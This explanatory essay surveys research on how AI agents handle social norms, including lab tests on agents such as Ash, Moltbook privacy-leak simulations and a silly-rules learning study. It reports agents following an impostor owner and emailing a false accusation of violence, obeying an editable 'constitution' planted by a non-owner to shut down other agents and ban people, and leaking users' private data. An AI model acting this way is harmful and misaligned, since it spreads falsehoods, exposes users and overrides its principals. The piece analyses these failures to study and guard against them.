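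This success led Shapira and colleagues to run another experiment after the two weeks, with a worse outcome. A researcher posing as Ash's owner accused a named person of planning violence and told Ash to spread the accusation. Ash emailed it to its contacts, and within minutes several of them were asking about it. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but couldn't because its account was suspended.

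Ash was itself the subject of such a report. At one researcher's request, it had tried to delete an email containing a password she had told it to keep secret, and then wrote about the episode on Moltbook. The next day, acquaintances outside the lab said that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft, although the researcher had volunteered the (fictional) password and approved the deletion.

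A rule against unverified accusations could have stopped Ash's email, but a strict version would also have stopped Doug's message, because he couldn't prove what the researcher wanted. A better rule would require an agent to say how it knows what it claims. Doug wrote that the researcher had asked him "the exact same thing", which Mira could check against her own messages. Ash had nothing like this to offer. A recipient who reads "someone claiming to be my owner told me this, and I haven't confirmed it" has little reason to forward it.

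An agent also has to check a claim against a source independent of it. In another case, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents rightly suspected a trick. They then messaged the Discord account to ask whether it was genuine. The reply was yes, but an impostor would have given the same answer. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both relied on the same account. Phoning the owner would have been a better test than having more agents check that account.

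### Information, not orders

Doug and Mira also provide the best example of how to use another agent's advice. Doug explained to Mira how he had learned to download research papers. His instructions failed on her machine, which had no browser, and the website flagged her as a bot. Mira tried each suggestion, told Doug what had happened and asked how he handled the obstacle, until an alternative address worked. She treated his advice as hypotheses to test, since his system might differ from hers.

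Ash, by contrast, followed rules from a researcher who wasn't its owner. The researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the text, and later added special days on which agents were to behave in particular ways. Ash complied when reminded of them. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. It also shared the constitution with Jarvis without being asked.

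This attack is awkward for anyone who wants agents to have social norms, because it took the form of social norms. According to Shapira and colleagues, the instructions aroused less suspicion as holidays than they would have as explicit rules. In another test, an agent rejected more than 14 variations on a cruder attack that used fake system commands and fake administrator tags. Agents evidently recognise some forged orders, but a group custom doesn't look like an order. An agent could guard against this by adopting a new standing rule only with its principal's approval, and by saving the approved text instead of a link to a document that others can change.

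The norm has to leave room for an agent to do what another agent asks. An agent contacts the heating company's agent, for example, to get it to book an engineer. The recipient can treat a request as information about what the sender wants, then check whether granting it falls within its own instructions and serves its principal. A repair booking passes easily. One of the lab's agents received a stranger's request to upload a picture to the web, which fails because granting it does nothing for the owner and uses computation that the owner pays for.

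The norm is also technically hard to follow, because a language model reads its principal's instructions and a stranger's message in the same stream of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which part has authority. Shapira and colleagues therefore regard the problem as structural. An agent can follow the norm most of the time, but a principal shouldn't rely on the norm to protect anything whose loss would do serious harm.

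### Loyalty and false statements

Under the norms so far, an agent should be sceptical of others and candid towards them, but its principal may want only the scepticism. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that the usual training goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty don't specify how an agent should protect its principal's strategic interests. It defines loyalty as preventing leaks that the other side can exploit and resisting manipulative information. On its benchmark of 10,298 samples in six domains, general capability didn't guarantee loyalty.

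Small models trained by practising against an opponent model leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less per response in single exchanges, and their decisions became up to 29 points more accurate. These gains all benefit the principal, so they don't settle how candid an agent should be with its opponent.

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once an agent distinguishes silence from lying. Suppose Ines would pay up to €400 for her boiler repair. Her agent has no duty to tell the heating company this, and if the company's agent asks, Ines's agent can reply that it doesn't discuss budgets. But it would be lying if it said she can't pay more than €250.

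Human bargaining norms are more permissive. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact to third parties, but under the official comment, statements about what a client would accept in a settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. An agent that never bluffs arguably puts its principal at a disadvantage against agents that do. But thousands of principals may use the same model, and if it bluffs for one of them, others will learn to discount what it says for all of them, including the true statements that make a quick agreement possible. An agent that always declines to answer questions about budgets gives Ines most of the protection of a bluff without teaching others to distrust the model.

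A falsehood from the principal is a different problem, because the agent may not know it is false. In the scheduling study, models refused direct requests to lie, but a malicious principal could present the false cancellation as a fact, and the agent would pass it on. The other side then lost a commitment even though the agent had not lied in the ordinary sense.

When an agent can't check such a statement, it can at least attribute it. "Diego tells me that your two o'clock is off" shows the recipient where the claim came from and that Diego's agent hasn't confirmed it. Attribution wouldn't stop a dishonest Diego, and some of the scheduling agents acted on claims they knew to be unverified, so the recipient still has to check with the organiser. But attribution makes the need to check obvious and leaves a record of who made the claim. Attributing everything would be tedious, but it matters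 when the other side might give something up because of the statement.

If Diego's agent can see an invitation showing that the event is still on, repeating his claim would be deceptive, even if the agent attributes it to him. The agent should raise the discrepancy with Diego and leave the claim out unless he can explain it. This limits the agent's loyalty, but an honest principal loses little, since a mistaken claim would probably embarrass him later.

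### Whether politeness does any work

People have good reasons to soften what they say to one another. *Politeness* (1987), by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, explains them through "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. *Does Machine "know" interpersonal pragmatics?* (2026) summarises positive face as the desire for approval and negative face as the desire for autonomy and freedom from imposition. Requests, refusals and corrections threaten one or the other. A speaker with a request can make it bluntly, show regard for the listener, minimise the imposition, hint, or say nothing at all.

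The choice depends on how serious the threat is, which Brown and Levinson express as

$$W = D + P + R,$$

where $D$ is the social distance between speaker and listener, $P$ is the listener's power over the speaker, and $R$ is how great an imposition the act counts as in their culture. A student who asks a professor to give up a commitment faces a high $P$ and a high $R$, so one would expect an elaborate apology. Confirming Thursday at two needs hardly any softening.

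Little of this literally applies between agents. Nobody has shown that an agent has a self-image to protect, and the imposition falls on its principal, who pays for the computation and whose calendar fills up. But politeness could still benefit the principals. People may read the messages afterwards, and if Ines's agent is rude to the heating company, it reflects badly on her. Phrases that minimise an imposition can also be informative. "Could she move to Friday, if nothing else is booked?" shows that the recipient may refuse and gives the condition for agreeing, which supports the norm of treating messages as information.

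Hints are less useful, because neither the other agent nor a human reading the log can be sure what they mean.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no stable relationship between tone and task performance, so polite wording won't reliably make another agent perform better. It also finds that models respond to the politeness of whoever is writing to them, and don't apply politeness norms robustly across cultures. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tests politeness among agents playing a social deduction game. It had people review both the strategy and the meaning of its polite wordings, because earlier research had recommended manually reviewing language models' annotations. Checking the meaning is useful in any such test, since softening a sentence can easily change what it asks for.

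Sensitivity to tone has benefits, but a hostile agent can exploit it. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) draws on Jonathan Culpeper's theory of impoliteness, which treats rudeness as a possible way to get what one wants. The student's threats in the scheduling study fit that description.

Reproach can pressure an agent as effectively as rudeness. Ash named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them objected. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. He rejected this and each later offer as insufficient, until Ash had deleted the researchers' names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who addressed it. When its owner told it to stay, it agreed at once. Ash owed the researcher an apology and the removal of his name. A rule requiring Ash to refer any further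 demands to its owner would have ended the episode much earlier.

The same restraint can keep courtesy from prolonging an exchange. An agent could add thanks or an apology to a message that has another purpose, but never send a message that contains nothing else. It would still confirm a booking, because the other agent needs to know that the booking succeeded, but the other agent would not acknowledge the confirmation. This rule would have prevented the exchanges of pleasantries in the scheduling study.

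A limit on courtesy wouldn't have stopped the agents Ash and Flux, because every message they exchanged had some content. A researcher who owned neither agent told each of them to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and designed a protocol for coordinating agents. The agents should have asked at the start whether their owner wanted the conversation.

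## How agents pick up norms that nobody wrote down

People pick up most of their manners from those around them. If agents did the same, nobody would have to write down rules about attribution or courtesy, or get every principal to install them. In experiments, groups of agents readily settle on shared habits, but it is much less clear that an agent can tell which of those habits the group enforces.

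### The naming game

The simplest of these experiments is a game with almost no content. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, borrowed it from research on how people come to agree on a name for something. In the standard version, 24 agents play, all running on the same model:

1. A program picks two of the agents at random.
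2. Both agents see the same ten letters, shuffled separately for each, and choose one without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory, which covers its last five games, now includes both choices and the payoff.

The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between two players and never mentions a group, so an agent has no reason to think its choice affects anyone except its partner. Two agents that choose letters at random match one time in ten, so each loses an average of 35 points per game (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50). If everyone used the same letter, each agent would gain 100 points every time, but no agent can make that happen alone.

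The groups still settled on a single letter. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly took over. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on two versions of Meta's Llama 3 agreed within 15 rounds of the whole group, while groups running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents converged at a similar speed.

These agents also seem to pass Leibo and colleagues' test for sensitivity to convention, which is to rewrite an actor's memory and check whether its behaviour changes. In a version of the game with only the letters Q and M, Ashery and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 99.9% of the time after two games in which both players had chosen M, but only 1.1% of the time after two games in which both had chosen Q.

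### Preferences that no single agent shows

Any letter would have worked equally well, but the groups favoured some over others, partly because individual agents already favoured them. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A even with an empty memory, so their groups always settled on A.

But groups also developed preferences that their members didn't start with. With an empty memory, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M over Q in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. By its third game, it chose M 56.3% of the time. From then on, M came up more often in agents' successful games, which reinforced the preference for it.

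The bias comes from how the agent responds to a mixed record. An agent that first played M while its partner played Q, then played Q while its next partner played M, went back to M 84.8% of the time. With the two letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. A developer who tested one agent with an empty memory would not see this difference. Ashery and colleagues also found a collective bias in a version of the model without instruction tuning, so the training that turns a model into an assistant is not the cause.

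None of this matters when the options are letters, but it would matter if agents were choosing between answering a stranger's question about a budget and declining to answer it. A group might settle on one option even though no principal had chosen it and no test of a single agent had predicted it.

### How few agents can change a convention

Ashery and colleagues next tested how firmly a group holds on to its letter. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added agents that always played the other one. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to win over everyone else.

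For the AI agents, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents. The 67% came from Llama 2, where the committed agents were a majority. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on their less favoured letter abandoned it without any outside pressure. When there were too few committed agents to convert the rest, the group ended up using a mix of letters, because the committed agents never switched.

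A low threshold is worrying on an open platform such as Moltbook, where one person can run dozens of agents. A company that wanted other people's agents to open every negotiation by naming a budget could deploy many agents that always do this.

This would probably be harder than in the game, though. A player loses nothing by switching from Q to M once its partners have switched, whereas an agent that starts naming its principal's budget makes the principal worse off. The game involves no conflict of interest, so it produces a convention, not yet a norm. The 50-point penalty falls equally on both players and comes from the game's rules, not from a disapproving partner. Each group also ran on a single model, from a generation that developers have long since replaced. Ashery and colleagues list mixed groups and more realistic conventions as future work.

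### Disclosure in a simulated community

An agent gains nothing by copying others that tell strangers about their users' jobs. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) tested whether such behaviour spreads anyway. The study simulated Moltbook with 124 communities and 2,533 agents, whose personalities came from agents that had introduced themselves on the real site. Each agent ran on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano and knew about 97 facts about an invented user, on subjects such as finances, health and employment.

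Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies, of which roughly 2,500 leaked information about a user. Replies leaked 12.8% of the time when the previous reply in the thread had leaked, and 1.6% of the time when it had not. Priyanshu and colleagues report this as a factor of eight in their abstract and results, but as 5.1 in their introduction, without explaining the difference. The published rates support only the factor of eight.

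The factor of eight sounds like an epidemic, but leaking replies were rare, so few replies had the chance to follow one. The overall rate for replies was 1.8%. If a share $x$ of replies came directly after a leak, then

$$0.128\,x + 0.016\,(1-x) = 0.018,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.018$. Even if imitation accounted for the whole difference between 12.8% and 1.6%, it would have caused about 0.2 percentage points of the 1.8%, or roughly one leaking reply in nine. The published rates are rounded, so this is a rough estimate, and it leaves out any influence from the opening post or from earlier replies. Still, most of the leaking replies directly followed a clean one.

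Some of the difference may not be imitation either. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in communities about memory and tools for agents to over 16% in the one for introductions. A leaking reply is therefore a sign that the thread is about personal matters, where the next reply would be more likely to leak in any case. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 5% of replies appear in places where every reply has a 16% chance of leaking, that the rest appear where the chance is 1%, and that no agent influences any other. The chance of a leak directly after another leak is then

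$$\frac{0.05\times0.16^2+0.95\times0.01^2}{0.05\times0.16+0.95\times0.01}\approx 7.9\%,$$

and after a clean reply it is about 1.6%. Topic alone would produce a factor of almost five. These proportions are made up, so they don't show that topic explains most of the real figure, but a comparison across all threads can't rule it out.

To test whether a leaking reply leads an agent to leak too, one can show it the same thread with and without that reply. Priyanshu and colleagues came close to this in a second experiment. They froze the simulated site and planted posts in which fictitious agents casually shared details about their users. The planted posts appeared in no communities, the busiest one, the busiest three, the busiest five, or all of them, depending on the version. The researchers then sent in one agent at a time. But they don't report leakage separately for each version, so readers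 can't tell whether the planted posts made a difference.

### Telling agents to keep quiet

The second experiment does show what happens when the agent's instructions forbid it to disclose private information. Priyanshu and colleagues give these counts of leaking posts and replies:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | −79% |
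| GPT-5-mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | −24% |
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | −20% |

The instruction worked well for GPT-5 and poorly for the other two. These are counts, not rates, so an agent could also lower its count by writing less. Priyanshu and colleagues state that leakage stayed above 37.8% even with instructions. That figure is presumably an average over models, given how far GPT-5's count fell.

Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that all these figures are upper bounds. A small model, GPT-5-nano, checked each message against the user's full profile without access to the thread it belonged to. It could detect that a message revealed an employer, but not whether the community's norms permitted it. The most common leaks were of general identity, which includes names, and many people would accept some of these in an introduction. But 767 posts and replies in the 25-day simulation revealed something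 about a user's mental health, which is harder to excuse.

If the agents in the simulation did copy one another's disclosures, they did so even though nothing penalised them for staying silent about their users. Priyanshu and colleagues call this "peer pressure", by which they mean only exposure to what other agents write. An agent that copies others this easily would pick up bad habits as well as good ones.

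### Rebukes on Moltbook

On the real Moltbook, agents sometimes object to what others post. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for this with keyword lists. They flagged a post as encouraging action if it contained a word or phrase such as "run", "must" or "how to". They counted a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained a warning such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this".

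The flagged posts drew a larger share of warnings than other posts, and slightly less endorsement. Insults were rare in both groups, and most comments fell into none of these categories. Manik and Wang conclude that agents regulate one another selectively, without moderators or human oversight.

The keywords can't quite support that conclusion. Suppose an agent posts that others must not install a certain skill because it steals passwords. The word "must" marks the post as encouraging action, so if another agent replies that the skill is indeed unsafe, the method counts the reply as a rebuke, even though the two agents agree. Posts about running software also tend to draw replies about risk, whether or not anyone disapproves of the post.

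Even real rebukes could have reached at most 15% of the posts, since the data contains only 5,712 comments on 39,026 posts. The snapshot may have missed many comments or been taken too early, because the site as a whole soon had about eight per post. Other studies don't clarify much either, and Priyanshu and colleagues, who reviewed the research on Moltbook, describe the agents' enforcement of norms as inconsistent.

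It is also doubtful that the habit of giving these warnings began on Moltbook. Models learn from human forums, where people often warn each other against running unknown commands, so an agent might write the same warning on its first day there. Better evidence of a local norm would be that agents changed their behaviour after being warned, or that other agents began to avoid the ones that had been warned. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they had no information on what agents did after reading a post or comment.

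### A rule the newcomer has to guess

A study of Moltbook can't separate what agents learned on the site from what they already knew. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) deal with this by using rules that no model is likely to have encountered before. They aim to measure normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which norms a group enforces and to follow them.

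The 48 rules are deliberately arbitrary. Of these, 38 concern things like symbols, length and stock phrases, such as a rule that every message must include a check mark or one that it must stay under 30 words. The other ten use invented words, such as beginning each message with "gramblix" or writing "drendal" in place of "and". Such norms, which researchers call "silly rules", don't affect anyone's welfare, but human groups have many of them, including dress codes and greeting rituals, and enforce them seriously.

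Two agents running on GPT-5-nano know the rule and always follow it, while a newcomer running on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, doesn't know it. The three discuss 50 hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test, with three rounds per question. If the newcomer's last message follows the rule, it receives the other agents' answers and reasoning. Otherwise, each of them replies "No response." At first the newcomer mostly watches the other two, but by the last question it takes part in every round. Reading the others' reasoning raises its score considerably, so it has good reason to learn the rule.

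In the baseline, the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten discussions, and it rarely followed the rule and got fewer than 30% of the questions right. Replacing the small model with Claude Sonnet didn't solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a separate component for norms, not just memory.

That may be right, but the baseline agents had another disadvantage. Their instructions contained no hint that the group might have a rule. If the others were unwilling to engage, the newcomer was supposed to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue". An agent that takes silence for reluctance will become friendlier or more persuasive, which doesn't help if the group is waiting for a check mark. Most of the added components came with prompts that included the fact that the group had a hidden convention or criterion. Giving the baseline agents the same hint would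 have shown how much of the improvement came from it.

The newcomer had to discover what kind of thing the rule was about. The naming game was easier in this respect because its prompt listed the possible choices and stated the payoffs, and after each game the agent could see what its partner had chosen.

### Four ways to work out a norm

Wynn and colleagues tested four such components, which they call normative modules. Each one takes the newcomer's draft and uses a language model, which can be larger than the newcomer's own, to edit it before the others see it:

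- Direct Edit shows the model past conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with them. It never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes a description of the rule in one or two sentences, then edits the draft to fit.
- Contrastive compares the insiders' messages with the newcomer's messages that got no answer, and looks for what makes the difference.
- Theory of Mind records what the newcomer currently believes about the rule, estimates what each insider believes, and combines the two into a new guess.

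All four helped, but none was reliable. The simplest, Direct Edit, did best on average, with the newcomer following the rule 61.4% of the time. Infer + Edit's success depended heavily on the model, ranging from 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B to 11.9% with GPT-5-nano and 5.9% with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, perhaps because a wrong description spoils every edit that follows from it. On six of the rules, Wynn and colleagues had the Theory of Mind module also estimate what the insiders thought of the newcomer, but this more elaborate reasoning raised its success only from 20.0% to 21.1%.

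The kind of rule mattered as well. These are averages over modules and models:

| Kind of rule | Example | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Add a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 60.8% |
| Put an invented word in a fixed place | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| Use a word at least so many times | "AI" at least three times | 41.8% |
| Replace an ordinary word | "drendal" for "and" | 30.1% |
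| Use a word an exact number of times | "true" exactly twice | 17.2% |

A model can add a check mark without looking at the rest of the message, but to use "true" exactly twice it has to keep count. So an agent with a low score may have discovered the rule and still miscounted. Some differences have no obvious explanation. With Direct Edit and Qwen3 8B, when the rule was to begin with an invented word, the newcomer did so in 62.0% of cases for "gramblix" but only 1.6% for "zorbax".

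Some of the prompts also conflicted with the rules. The prompt the Contrastive module used to edit drafts required plain text with no special characters, although about a third of the rules required a symbol or an emoji. The Theory of Mind prompt included an instruction to ignore differences in length, which made a 30-word limit hard to discover. Wynn and colleagues attribute the uneven results to factors such as how models split up words and which templates they have learned, but the prompts may also have contributed.

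### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Real groups have habits as well as rules, so Wynn and colleagues gave each of the two insiders quirks of its own that the group didn't enforce. In one case the rule was to include a lightning bolt, and the quirks were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module inferred that every response had to include all four. It also gave a purpose for some of them, such as using stars for secondary points in lists.

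This was typical. The better a newcomer followed the rule, the more of the quirks it also copied, and many newcomers copied the quirks more often than they followed the rule. The two modules that take refusals into account, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied the quirks somewhat less but still copied them. This is hardly surprising for Direct Edit, because its prompt asks for a draft consistent with the conversations, which include the quirks.

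The newcomer is arguably right to copy all four markers, because getting an answer to a message that has them all doesn't show that three are unnecessary, and including a star takes almost no effort. A person in a foreign country might also copy a few more gestures than necessary, to be safe. Children similarly copy pointless steps that an adult has demonstrated, because they think the steps are part of how the task is done.

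But the newcomer had the evidence it needed to find the rule. Both insiders followed the rule, while each quirk belonged to only one of them, so comparing the two would have narrowed the candidates. It could also have left out two of the four candidate markers and checked whether it still got an answer. That would have shown which pair contained the rule, and a second test would have identified it. The newcomer had up to 150 rounds of discussion.

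Children also copy more selectively when copying has a downside. To test agents for this, Wynn and colleagues capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words and told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. They also gave the insiders wordy quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that understood the situation would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. Instead, rule-following and accuracy both fell steeply for nearly all modules and models, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model.

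Wynn and colleagues take this to mean that the agents kept copying until they had no room for anything else. That is the most likely explanation, especially since the agents that had copied most before also had the largest drops in performance. But it is still an inference from those drops. A long sonnet could also have distracted the modules from the rule, so that they never found it.

### From silly rules to real manners

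An arbitrary rule is a good test of whether an agent can learn something local, because the agent can't fall back on what it already knows. For the same reason, the test is weak evidence of how well agents behave among ordinary strangers. Unlike "drendal", most etiquette is familiar to a model, which has read many examples of people thanking, apologising and waiting their turn. Many rules also have a purpose that helps an agent guess them. If a heating supplier's agent ignores requests without an order number, another agent can probably work out that the supplier needs the number to find the order.

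The experiment was also unusually strict. The insiders never explained their refusals, and nothing in the newcomer's published prompts suggests asking about rules. A real newcomer could ask what it had done wrong, and many groups would answer. Human groups do often punish people by ignoring them without giving a reason, as Wynn and colleagues point out, but agents don't have to do the same.

In other ways, real conversations are harder. Silence had only one possible cause in the experiment, but an agent in a real chatroom may get no reply because the others are offline, because they answer only when mentioned, or because they had nothing useful to add. Suppose agents fail to answer 40% of proper messages and all improper ones. If a newcomer initially thinks its message was equally likely to be proper or improper, one silence raises the probability that it broke a rule to only about 71% (1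 / (1 + 0.4)). Silence is even weaker evidence of disapproval if agents follow the advice to stay quiet unless they can contribute something.

The newcomer model was small, but this limits the conclusions only somewhat, because the modules handled much of the task and some of them used larger models. The three module models averaged 68.5% (Gemma 4 31B), 35.8% (Qwen3 8B) and 34.5% (GPT-5-nano). Even Gemma 4 31B, the highest-scoring of them, is far from the strongest systems of October 2026, and a stronger model might well follow single rules more reliably. It is less clear that it would stop copying the quirks, because the best rule-followers in the experiment copied the most. All the results also come from one kind of task, with a single newcomer in a group whose rules were already stable.

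### Copying and knowing what is enforced

When an agent does what its neighbours do, an observer can't tell whether it knows which of their habits are compulsory. The test by Leibo and colleagues doesn't separate the two either, because it rewrites what others did and leaves open how they reacted to breaches. A modified version could do so. Divide the agent's memory into a record $b$ of how the others behave and a record $s$ of which messages they refused to answer. Now keep $b$ as it is and replace $s$ with $s'$, in which leaving out the behaviour $a$ no longer leads to a refusal. An agent that responds to enforcement should satisfy

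$$p(a \mid o, b, s') < p(a \mid o, b, s),$$

where $o$ is the situation it faces. For an agent that merely copies, the two probabilities are equal. Wynn and colleagues suggest something close to this when they call for agents that can ask whether a response would have met with a refusal without a certain behaviour. Nobody seems to have run the test in this form.

The difference between a common habit and an enforced norm matters most when the habit can harm someone. Suppose Ines's agent joins a message board where heating companies' agents answer questions about repairs. All the customers' agents there give the boiler's model number, and most also mention when their users will be away. The companies ignore questions without a model number, but they would answer just as readily without the travel dates. If Ines's agent copies the others, it tells everyone on the board when her flat will be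 empty. If it knew that the board enforces only the model number, it could leave out the dates and still get the same answer.

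## Norms written in plain language

So that her agent doesn't have to guess, Ines could write down a rule: "On message boards, give the boiler's model number, but never say when I'm away." An instruction file is a plain-language document of such rules that an agent reads at the start of a session. The companies that develop models also write much longer documents about how they want the models to behave. Both can contain norms, but they affect an agent in different ways.

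### From text to behaviour

A language model produces a response $a$ with probability

$$p_\theta(a \mid c, o),$$

where $o$ is the message it has just received, $c$ is everything else in its context, and $\theta$ stands for the numerical parameters set during training. An instruction file changes $c$, while a developer's document can change $\theta$.

OpenClaw's *System prompt*, a page of the harness's documentation from around May 2026, explains the first route. For every run, the harness assembles a system prompt, which is the text that comes before the conversation, and inserts several files from the agent's workspace into it. AGENTS.md contains rules of conduct, SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and USER.md contains facts about its owner. The model reads all of this as text. The documentation calls the prompt's safety rules advisory and recommends software controls, such as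 restricted tools and required approvals, for firm limits.

Some rules never reach the model. By default, the harness cuts text from any file longer than 12,000 characters. Helper agents that the main agent starts receive AGENTS.md but not SOUL.md, so they would miss a privacy rule that the owner put only in SOUL.md.

The second route is training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Training on such rankings makes the preferred kind of response more likely, even when the document isn't in the context. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals.

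An owner can edit an instruction file in seconds, but the change affects only that owner's agent. A developer has to retrain a model to change its parameters, and the change then reaches every agent that runs on the new model.

### OpenClaw's rules for group chats

OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* gives owners a starting set of rules. In a group chat, the agent should respond when someone mentions it or asks it something, when it can add clear value, when humour fits, when it can correct important misinformation, or when someone wants a summary. It should stay silent when people are chatting casually, when someone has already answered, when it would only write "yeah" or "nice", when the conversation is going well without it, or when a reply would interrupt.

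These are good manners for one agent among people, but some of them work less well among agents:

| Rule | One agent among people | Ten agents with different principals |
|---|---|---|
| Respond when asked | A direct question is easy to recognise | "Does anyone know a plumber?" asks all ten |
| Respond when adding clear value | The agent has to judge only its own reply | Several agents may have the same useful reply |
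| Stay silent if someone has answered | Works if the answer has arrived | Fails while several agents are writing at once |
| Don't reply with just "yeah" or "nice" | Reduces clutter | Also prevents acknowledgment loops |
| Send one reply, not several fragments | Reduces clutter | Still allows ten replies |
| Acknowledge with an emoji reaction | Doesn't interrupt anyone | Ends the exchange, if harnesses don't pass reactions on to their models |

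The fourth rule covers only group chats, though, so it wouldn't apply to private loops like those in the scheduling study.

Some of the rules also conflict. Humour often fits best when people are chatting casually, which is when the agent should stay silent. The template's developers have fixed a similar conflict in the rules for contacting the owner unprompted. An agent should write if it has been silent for more than eight hours but stay quiet if nothing is new, and both conditions can hold at once. In the current version, the agent should stay quiet when they do, but the rules for group chats have no such tie-breaker.

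Another rule requires an agent to ask its owner before taking any outbound action the owner didn't request. A useful remark in a group chat is an outbound action, so an agent that followed this rule literally would ask permission before making one. Most people would assume that the more specific rule about group chats takes precedence. A model may well apply the rules the same way, but two models could resolve the conflict differently.

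The harness can also make silence harder. If an owner lets the agent respond without being mentioned, OpenClaw by default treats every group message as a request that needs an answer. To stay silent, the model has to write a specific marker, because the harness treats an empty reply as a failure and tries to recover from it. ClawHub's *Group Chats*, an installable copy of earlier group rules, still has agents use an older marker that no longer works for this purpose. If an owner installs it, the agent could try to stay silent and fail.

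### A participant or a representative

In July 2026, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* still described an agent in a group as "a participant, not their voice or their proxy", where "their" refers to the agent's owner. By default, an agent now participates as itself. If its owner asks it to post on their behalf, it does so, sharing only what is intended for that audience. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* now makes the same exception.

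The old rule protected owners from commitments they hadn't made. If Ines's agent wrote "Friday works" in a group of her friends, nobody was supposed to take that as her acceptance. But an agent that can never be a proxy can't arrange a repair or negotiate a price, so the new rule suits agents that deal with other people's agents better.

Unless an agent makes it clear in the message, readers have to guess whether it is speaking for its user or only offering information. An agent working for Ines speaks for her when it writes "Ines asks whether Friday at eight suits everyone", but only offers information when it writes "I found two restaurants that cook to order". An instruction file could require the agent to make this distinction whenever someone might rely on it.

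The July version of the privacy rule also differed from the current one. It told agents never to "exfiltrate" private data, a computer security term for moving data out of a system without permission. The current version tells them not to share private data with people or services the user didn't ask for. This wording is closer to contextual integrity because whether sharing is allowed depends on the recipient. If Ines asks her agent to tell a restaurant about a guest's allergy, the rule clearly allows it.

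But the rule doesn't limit which facts the recipient gets. Once Ines has asked her agent to write to Marco, he is a recipient she asked for, and the rule doesn't distinguish between telling him about her diet and telling him her diagnosis. The agent has to work out what she intended him to know.

A more dependable rule limits what the agent reads. The agent may load MEMORY.md, which holds its long-term notes, only in direct chats with its owner. A model can't quote from a file that isn't in its context. The template doesn't restrict USER.md in this way, though that file can include the owner's preferences and relationships.

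The July version also gave a reason for the restriction: the notes contain personal context that must not leak to strangers. The current version omits this reason. An agent that knew it might apply it to USER.md too, although nobody seems to have tested whether stating the reason makes a difference.

### What Anthropic wants from Claude

Anthropic's constitution recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, operators (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude), and users. Another person's agent is not a principal, even if it is also a copy of Claude. The guidance for dealing with such an agent includes the following:

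- Claude doesn't have to follow the other agent's instructions.
- It should be courteous as long as the other agent maintains basic courtesy, and may treat it with suspicion if it becomes adversarial.
- In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests.
- Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, although it may decline to share information.

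Claude should also treat instructions in documents, emails and search results as information, not as commands. When Claude directs helper agents, it acts as their operator or user, so they should normally follow its instructions, while Claude should treat what they send back only as information. Agents that work for two strangers have no such relationship, so neither has to obey the other.

The honesty standard is stricter than lawyers' bargaining norms because it would stop Ines's agent from bluffing about her budget. Anthropic reasons partly that a lie in one conversation can damage trust in Claude in many others, as in the earlier case against bluffing. The company also counts technically true statements as deceptive if they create a false impression, so the agent could not use a vague "this week is difficult" to suggest that Ines has no free time when she does.

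The condition on courtesy could cause trouble between agents with different habits. An agent that never sends a message just to say thanks, as the earlier advice on loops recommends, might seem discourteous to one that expects such messages. This matters little if the second agent only becomes curt, but more if it starts to distrust accurate information.

Anthropic lists privacy among the values Claude has to weigh, along with education, creativity, the rule of law and others, in no particular order. It also forbids Claude to help operators violate users' privacy. Ines's agent could not work out from either provision whether to tell Marco's agent about her diet, so it would have to rely on her instructions or its own judgment.

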